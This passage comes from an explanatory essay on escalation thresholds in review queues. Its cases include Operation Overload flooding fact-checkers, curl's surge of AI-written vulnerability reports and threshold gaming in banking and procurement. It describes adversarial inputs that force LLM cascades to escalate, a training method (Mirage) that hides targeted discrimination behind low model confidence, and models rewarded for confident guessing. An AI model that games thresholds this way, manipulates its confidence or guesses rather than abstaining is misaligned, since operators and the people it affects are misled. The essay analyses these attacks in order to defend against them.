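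The software then multiplies the hourly loss by the post's lifetime and compares the result with the number of similar posts already waiting. With a lifetime of 50 hours, the first type scores 25 and the second 200. If each waiting post counts as one unit, the software stops adding posts of the first type once 25 are waiting, and posts of the second type once 200 are waiting. It resumes when the queue shortens, so nobody has to set a new threshold when reviewers go on holiday or a news event doubles the number of posts.

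Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised policy that has the same review capacity but reviews its selected posts without delay. Regret can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post if a platform relies on software alone or reviewers alone, but it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime under their rule. If posts stayed in circulation 100 times as long, regret could be 100 times as large under the simple policies but only about ten times as large under the rule. They prove that no deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth.

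The result assumes that reviewers are always right, which is doubtful for difficult claims. The basic rule also assumes that the typical harm of each type of post is already known. A second version estimates this harm from reviewers' decisions. A full queue would slow that learning, so this version gives priority to one post at a time from a type whose typical harm is still too uncertain.

### When someone fills the queue on purpose

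Suppose the team can again do 200 deep checks a day, and the threshold escalates 200 genuine claims containing 60 mistakes. Someone then submits 400 junk claims that look just as uncertain. If reviewers draw 200 claims at random from the 600, they check about 67 genuine claims, including 20 of the mistakes. About 81 of the day's 1,000 genuine claims then get wrong verdicts, compared with 44 on a normal day. Escalating 200 genuine claims at random would have left 84 wrong, so the junk cancels almost all the benefit of the confidence score.

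Ranking by confidence can make the problem worse. If the junk looks more uncertain than any genuine claim, reviewers who start with the least certain claims will spend the whole day on junk and reach none of the 60 mistakes. Lowering the threshold as the backlog grows doesn't help either, because it drops the genuine claims first. Lykouris and Weng's rule can handle a sudden surge in posts, but it assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless posts within each type stays the same, and junk that resembles genuine posts changes that mix.

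A flood costs the sender very little. At the 0.1 cents per article reported in *VEX-Bench*, 400 machine-written articles would cost about 40 cents.

### Operation Overload

The main real case of deliberate flooding is Operation Overload, a Russian influence campaign that had begun by September 2023. Its operators fabricate videos, screenshots and photographs of graffiti, then ask fact-checkers and newsrooms to verify them. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), which drew on material from more than 20 fact-checking organisations, found that the operators had targeted over 800 organisations with nearly 2,400 tweets and sent more than 200 emails to newsrooms.

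The operators also planted the fakes on Telegram, X and websites they controlled, so each would appear to be spreading when a fact-checker looked into it. This exploits a common triage method, since desks that rank claims by harm usually treat wide circulation as a reason to check them.

CheckFirst found more than 250 fact-checks and debunks that mentioned the fakes, and concluded that the campaign had achieved its goals. Full Fact would need nearly five months to publish that many articles at its 2025 rate. But the total covers many organisations, and some of the articles may have mentioned a fake only in passing. The total also doesn't show which other claims went unchecked as a result.

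The amplification risk described earlier is especially serious here because the operators want debunks to spread their fakes. A reasonable compromise is to do enough work to identify the fake, keep the finding on file, and publish only once people outside the campaign are sharing it. Desks can also report on the campaign as a whole, as CheckFirst did, without giving each fake its own article.

The campaign was still active in 2026. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026), written with Julia Smirnova for the German research organisation CeMAS, describes its activity before state and local elections in Germany. Between 30 June and 28 August, CeMAS documented 141 different videos, more than two a day, that falsely accused 53 politicians of addiction or of crimes such as murder and corruption. Meyer presumes that the campaign aims to tie up fact-checkers as well as influence voters.

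In October the operators turned to the riots in France. *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes an internal EU assessment of the campaign. Some of the campaign's videos falsely claimed that migrants had raped protesters or that terrorist attacks were imminent. The assessment found no evidence that Russia had started or escalated the unrest.

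A separate French government assessment compared audiences for posts about the unrest on X over three days. The ten most-viewed posts from pro-Russian accounts had 2.8 million views. The top ten from accounts linked to the American MAGA movement had more than 49 million, and the top ten from Israeli officials, media and influencers had more than 35 million. The French ministry objected to the narratives in these posts, but not every post necessarily contained a false claim. Still, a desk that chose what to check based on what arrived in its inbox could have spent those days on fakes that few people had seen.

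### A flood of accurate reports at curl

A queue can also overflow when nobody intends any harm. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations in phones, cars and other devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and the maintainers work out whether it is real. In September 2025 their seven-member security team was receiving three or four reports a week. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that each took between a few hours and several days to assess.

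Many reports at the time were AI-written junk about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. curl had paid rewards for finding flaws since 2019, and Stenberg's blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the rewards would stop at the end of January 2026. The number of reports then fell sharply. But curl had also switched reporting platforms, and Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the switch might explain part of the drop. In March curl returned to the old platform, still without rewards.

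The relief was short. By May more than one report a day was arriving, about twice the 2025 rate, according to *The pressure* (2026). Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that junk has practically disappeared since the spring and that reports are now typically accurate, though far too long. AI tools had become better at finding bugs, but not at telling which bugs are security flaws. According to the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), better reports also take longer to assess. Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who sent junk for money, but it did not limit accurate reports about trivial problems.

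In July the maintainers stopped taking reports, except from customers with paid support contracts. They came back rested, and no emergency had arisen. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited, though he doubted it.

The load then grew again. In his newsletter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the following days. Even at half a working day each, that would keep five people busy full-time. Yet the maintainers couldn't safely ignore the queue. That autumn Anthropic reported a flaw that curl rated HIGH, the second-highest of its four severity levels. It was the first at that level since 2023, and the maintainers brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix it, as Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

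Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of LOW and MEDIUM severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them, and has kept its private queue for HIGH and CRITICAL ones. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below HIGH. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before a fix is available.

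The maintainers then asked Anthropic to scan curl regularly, and in November they received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that they confirmed five, all rated LOW, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, up from about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year, partly because curl had raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability.

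Raising that bar resembles the moving threshold that Lykouris and Weng recommend, but it saves less time because the maintainers still have to assess a report before they can downgrade it. They also remain under pressure. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 5 December 2026 that another 25 LOW findings had arrived that week and that the team had put them all off until after its next release.

### Forcing an automated cascade to escalate

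When the upper tier is a language model, a flood increases spending before it causes delay. If someone made all 1,000 claims in the running example look uncertain, the operator would spend 51,000 units instead of 11,000, and mistakes would fall from 44 to about 20. But if the operator capped spending at 200 deep checks, genuine claims would again have to compete for places. The same would happen if the operator limited spending by escalating only the least certain 20% of claims.

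Some attackers would simply want better service. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *FORCED DEFERRAL*, point out that a user can gain from making a cascade escalate, because the expensive model answers and the provider pays. They tested this on cascades that answer questions about images, using altered images that lower the cheap model's confidence. On MMMU, one of three question sets, the average probability that a small Gemma model assigned to its own answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04, and for a small Qwen model it fell from 0.73 to 0.09.

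The altered questions scored 0.04 on average, so very few could have reached 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 would escalate more than nine in ten of them. Agreement between a model's answers also fell by about half, so repeated sampling was vulnerable too. Liu and colleagues found that escalation rose consistently across question sets, model families and confidence measures, and that processing the images first did not stop the attack. They assumed that the attacker could study the cheap model or a closely related one, which is realistic when an operator uses a published model.

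Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, tested attacks using altered text on 33 cascade configurations. In the worst cases, token costs rose by 148.9% and running time by 108.9%. If spending rises in proportion to tokens, a cascade that normally costs 40% as much as using the expensive model for everything would then cost about as much. Other attacks cut accuracy by up to 84.6%. They argue that the weakness is inherent in the usual cascade design, and call for defences that protect the cheap model and the escalation rule together.

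### Remedies and the honest claims they delay

The following table shows the results of four remedies for the flood of 400 junk claims. The team can still do 200 deep checks, and when a group has more claims than there are checks available, the team chooses among them at random. The second column gives the assumption behind each result.

| Remedy | Assumption | Genuine claims checked | Mistakes reached |
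|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 junk claims, 200 genuine | 67 | 20 |
| Limit of two claims per sender per day | The junk comes from 50 accounts | 133 | 40 |
| Grouping duplicates | The junk is 40 fakes, each sent ten times | 167 | 50 |
| Reserving 150 checks for claims the desk finds itself | The desk found 150 of the genuine claims | 156 | 47 |
| Known senders first | Known senders sent 120 of the genuine claims | 133 | 40 |

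Rate limits fail if the attacker has enough accounts. With 200 accounts, all 400 junk claims would get through. Rate limits also penalise honest people who send a lot. At two reports a day, Anthropic would have needed more than three weeks to submit its 45 findings to curl, although it had just found the project's most serious flaw in three years. A limit on open submissions is gentler, because a sender can submit more as soon as reviewers deal with the earlier ones. In October, curl adopted this kind of limit for proposed code changes, allowing each contributor two open at a time.

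Grouping duplicates delays the fewest honest claims, and it also helps when nobody is attacking. According to Stenberg's slides, curl gets duplicates because several people run the same tools. But grouping can merge claims that only look alike, as the software that matched Snopes and PolitiFact articles sometimes did. If a desk's software merges a genuine claim with a fake, the genuine claim could get the fake's verdict without anyone reading it. Grouping also helps less against a campaign that keeps producing new material, as Operation Overload did with its 141 videos, unless fact-checkers can recognise the common source.

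Reserved capacity protects some claims by making others wait longer. In the example, the desk checks all 150 of the claims it found itself, but the 50 genuine claims from the public compete with 400 junk ones for 50 places. About 44 of the genuine claims have to wait, compared with 33 if there were no reserve. Those 44 might include rumours from private messaging groups that the desk can't monitor. A desk can also reserve places by severity, as curl does, but it then has to check the severity itself, because people tend to overstate the importance of what they report. On quiet days, the desk should release unused reserved places to other claims.

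Sender reputation puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Of the 80 genuine claims from unknown senders in the example, the team checks only about 13. Stenberg's February wish list for a reporting system included rate limits and a minimum account age, and he expected to need shared information about how reporters had behaved elsewhere. An attacker can get around these measures by opening accounts early and sending a few valid reports first. A witness who has never contacted a fact-checker can't prepare in the same way, so a desk that uses reputation should reserve some of its checks for unknown senders chosen at random.

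## Who gains by gaming the threshold

Some people flood the upper tier to keep it busy, while others want to keep their claims out of it. The companies that build and run checkers also have reasons to escalate fewer cases, or the wrong ones.

### Staying just under the limit

The best evidence on how people respond to a known threshold comes from banking. US banks must report any cash deposit over $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the report, which is called structuring. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, gives the example of someone who deposits $9,900 on several different days. Structuring is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. FinCEN figures cited in Berkovic's *What is Structuring in Banking?* show that banks reported suspected structuring 1.25 million times in fiscal year 2025, in about a quarter of all their suspicious activity reports.

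Some of these suspicions will be mistaken. The FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, warns examiners not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday is structuring.

A Czech reform allows a better estimate of how much people manipulate a threshold. From July 2006, officials could award a public contract by inviting at least five firms of their choice to bid, as long as their own estimate of the contract's value was below a new limit. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that contracts then bunched just below the limits, especially for construction and services.

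The figures here come from a 2015 draft of the study, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, which covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. Palguta and Pertold sorted the contracts into bands of 250,000 crowns (about $12,500) and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each band, leaving out the three bands just below the limit. For construction, those three bands held about four times as many contracts as the curve predicted, an excess of 581. They held about twice as many as predicted for services and 1.7 times as many for goods.

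Officials' preference for round numbers could also produce a spike like this, so Palguta and Pertold compared the same bands before and after the reform. The number of construction contracts in each band rose to between 2.6 and 4.4 times its earlier level. The spike also stayed at the legal limit as construction prices rose, which suggests that officials were responding to the limit rather than to a need for projects of a certain size.

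Other evidence in the draft suggests favouritism, although officials may have wanted only to save time. Just below the limits, firms with untraceable owners became three times as likely to win the contract, and they charged higher prices. But avoiding a threshold isn't always harmful. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found similar bunching in Italian public works, where it reduced the number of bidders but improved some outcomes.

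*Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) found that Colombian officials lowered a contract's value or divided it into several contracts to keep contracts below a threshold. Someone spreading a false claim could do either. Suppose a claim would do 1,000 units of harm, and p and q have their average values of 0.90 and 0.98. A deep check prevents an expected 80 units of harm and costs 50, so the claim gets one. If the author splits the claim into two posts that would each do 500 units of harm, a deep check on either post prevents an expected 40 units, which is less than it costs, so neither post gets one.

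A desk can counter splitting by adding up the harm from related posts, much as US banks must add up related same-day cash transactions. It can also look for bunching in its own scores. In the Czech data, about three-quarters of the construction contracts in the three bands were there because of the limit, so an inspector picking at random from those bands would usually have found a manipulated contract. But the method can't show which contracts were manipulated.

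### Models that learn to guess

Developers can gain from a language model that rarely expresses uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing is then always the better choice, as with the reinforcement learning rewards described earlier. Developers select and tune models using tests scored this way, so they end up favouring models that guess.

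Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave little. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the problem. The models answered 4,326 factual questions without being told how wrong answers would be scored. The last column deducts a point for each wrong answer.

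| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

An operator who chose by accuracy would pick o4-mini. As the first tier of a cascade that escalates unanswered questions, it would escalate only 26 of every 1,000 questions and answer 768 incorrectly. GPT-5-mini would escalate 632 and answer 208 incorrectly.

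The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering then pays only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, or p > t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2, but the later version corrects it.) A model's expected score from answering is then 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points at 80% confidence and −0.20 at 70%. This is Chow's rule expressed as an exam score, and the 0.93 threshold in the running example corresponds to a penalty of about 13.

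Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to established benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question's instructions. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others, so developers have to guess which kind the testers want. Stating the penalty makes it possible for one model to do well under all of them. When the instructions said to guess every time, GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so caution no longer put GPT-5-mini behind.

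Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating a penalty of 1 raised each model's score under that penalty by 3 to 20 points. They also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. When the penalty of 1 was stated, the safeguard raised every score.

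### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The models in the same experiment were far from following the rule. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question, although they generally abstained more as the penalty rose.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that 12 versions of small open models responded even less to the threshold. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording, and readers of a benchmark that reported only the abstention rate could have mistaken this for compliance with the threshold.

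Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain the result. Even when Moon told the models the probability that a given answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, their choices barely depended on the threshold. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more to the threshold.

Training may help models behave differently at different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that failed to teach this and proposes a new method. An operator can also apply the threshold outside the model, as most cascades do. In Moon's tests, an external threshold on recalibrated confidence clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 0.5. But when Moon calibrated the scores on one set of questions and used them on another, the external threshold did worse than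 the instruction at 0.75.

Kalai and colleagues themselves object that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still guess in ordinary use. This matters less in a cascade, where the operator writes the instructions and can include the penalty every time. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this use of stated payoffs with models that the operator can't retrain.

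Developers and testers have adopted the penalty more readily than the stated threshold. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" of right answers minus wrong ones, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its later report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes this as the key measure for factual questions. Artificial Analysis now also calls its AA-Omniscience score a "net score". A penalty of 1 per wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, which is far too low for the running example. Many popular tests have no penalty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the most widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, still give nothing for abstaining.

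### Operators who move the threshold

An operator pays for every deep check but may bear only part of the harm from a mistake, as with the misdiagnoses in the first section. Suppose the firm in the running example bears a fifth of the harm, so it loses 200 units per mistake instead of 1,000. The threshold that suits the firm then falls from 0.93 to 0.98 − 50/200 = 0.73.

With the four confidence levels used earlier, the firm would stop escalating the 100 claims at 80% confidence. This would save it 5,000 units and leave about 18 more mistakes, which would cost the firm 3,600 units and everyone else 14,400. The firm's published figures could even look better, because the deep check would now change about 40% of escalated verdicts, up from 31%. An outsider might conclude that the firm had become better at choosing what to escalate.

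A firm can also misuse escalation to turn people away. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly could draw a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model give them artificially low confidence scores, then sends them into a slow, demanding review. Many give up, and the lender's records show few rejections.

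Rabanser and colleagues built a training method, Mirage, to show that a model can be made less confident about a targeted group. The model trains normally on everyone else, but for that group the method pushes the probabilities close to an even split while leaving the right answer slightly ahead. In a loan decision with two outcomes, the target might be 60% for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one. The model still gives the right verdict, but its confidence is low enough to trigger a review.

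One test targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the cases. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before Mirage and 93.7% afterwards. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on all five datasets tested, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

An auditor can detect the manipulation by checking the model's calibration on cases with known answers, because the model reports about 60% confidence on cases it gets right far more often. At the confidence level that Mirage targeted, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points in the loan test. It was 33 points in a test where the model estimated age from photographs and the manipulation targeted white men.

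A dishonest firm could send the auditor false scores, so Rabanser and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the scores came from the firm's model without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model and about 333 seconds for the photograph model, so an audit of 1,000 cases would take seven minutes for the first and almost four days for the second.

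The audit works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group, and a milder version of Mirage is harder to detect. A poor result doesn't prove dishonesty, since models can be badly calibrated by accident. A lender could also leave the scores alone and hold one group to a stricter threshold, which a calibration test wouldn't reveal, so the auditor needs to see the escalation decisions as well as the scores.

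### How much of the rule to publish

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for senders to aim just past it, but they may still find it by experiment. If a sender can adjust a claim's score precisely and see whether the claim is escalated, seven tries are enough to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. Secrecy also protects an operator who moves the threshold to save money.

Partly random escalation is a better defence, because the operator can publish the odds. Suppose a desk escalates every claim with a confidence score up to 0.90, then lowers the chance of escalation steadily to 10% at 0.94 and keeps it there for higher scores. A rewording that raises a claim's score by 0.01 lowers its chance of a deep check by at most 23 percentage points, whereas under a fixed threshold the same rewording could lower it from 100% to zero. Even a false claim with the highest score has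 a 10% chance of a deep check. In the running example, this adds 80 deep checks and raises the total loss from 55,000 units to 56,600.

Random selection lets dishonest operators blame chance for any claims they fail to check, so an outside auditor should keep a record of the draws or run them.

Published escalation rates would show that a firm had halved its deep checks, though a change in the incoming claims could produce the same drop. They are much less useful for detecting discrimination. If a lender that normally reviews 20% of applications began to review everyone in the 2% group from the loan test, its overall rate would rise only to about 22%. Separate rates for each group would reveal the change only if someone thought to count young applicants with low credit scores who wanted home improvement loans. An operator can also keep its rate steady while making worse choices about which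 claims to escalate. In the running example, the published rate would still be 20% if the operator chose claims at random.

Whether it is safe to publish a threshold depends on what people gain by responding to it. A model told that it will lose 3 points for a wrong answer scores best by abstaining when its confidence is below 75%, which is what the operator wants. But a bank customer who knows about the $10,000 rule and wants to avoid a report has an incentive to deposit $9,900. Lowering the limit would probably just lead such customers to make smaller deposits, and would add to the many reports that already go unused, according to the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

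An operator could publish the general rule, the error rates from random audits and the escalation rates by group, but show the exact thresholds and every change to them only to an outside auditor. It could then publish old thresholds once it had replaced them. Artificial Analysis similarly publishes some of the questions in its test and withholds others. Across 86 models, average scores were 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign that developers had gained by training on the public questions.

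Withholding the threshold is hardest to defend to someone the system has turned away. A loan applicant can't contest an "uncertain" label without knowing the score and the threshold behind it, but the next applicant could use both to adjust an application. A lender can usually disclose them safely because a credit record is hard to fake. A fact-checking desk has more reason to keep its exact threshold private, since anyone can easily reword a false claim.
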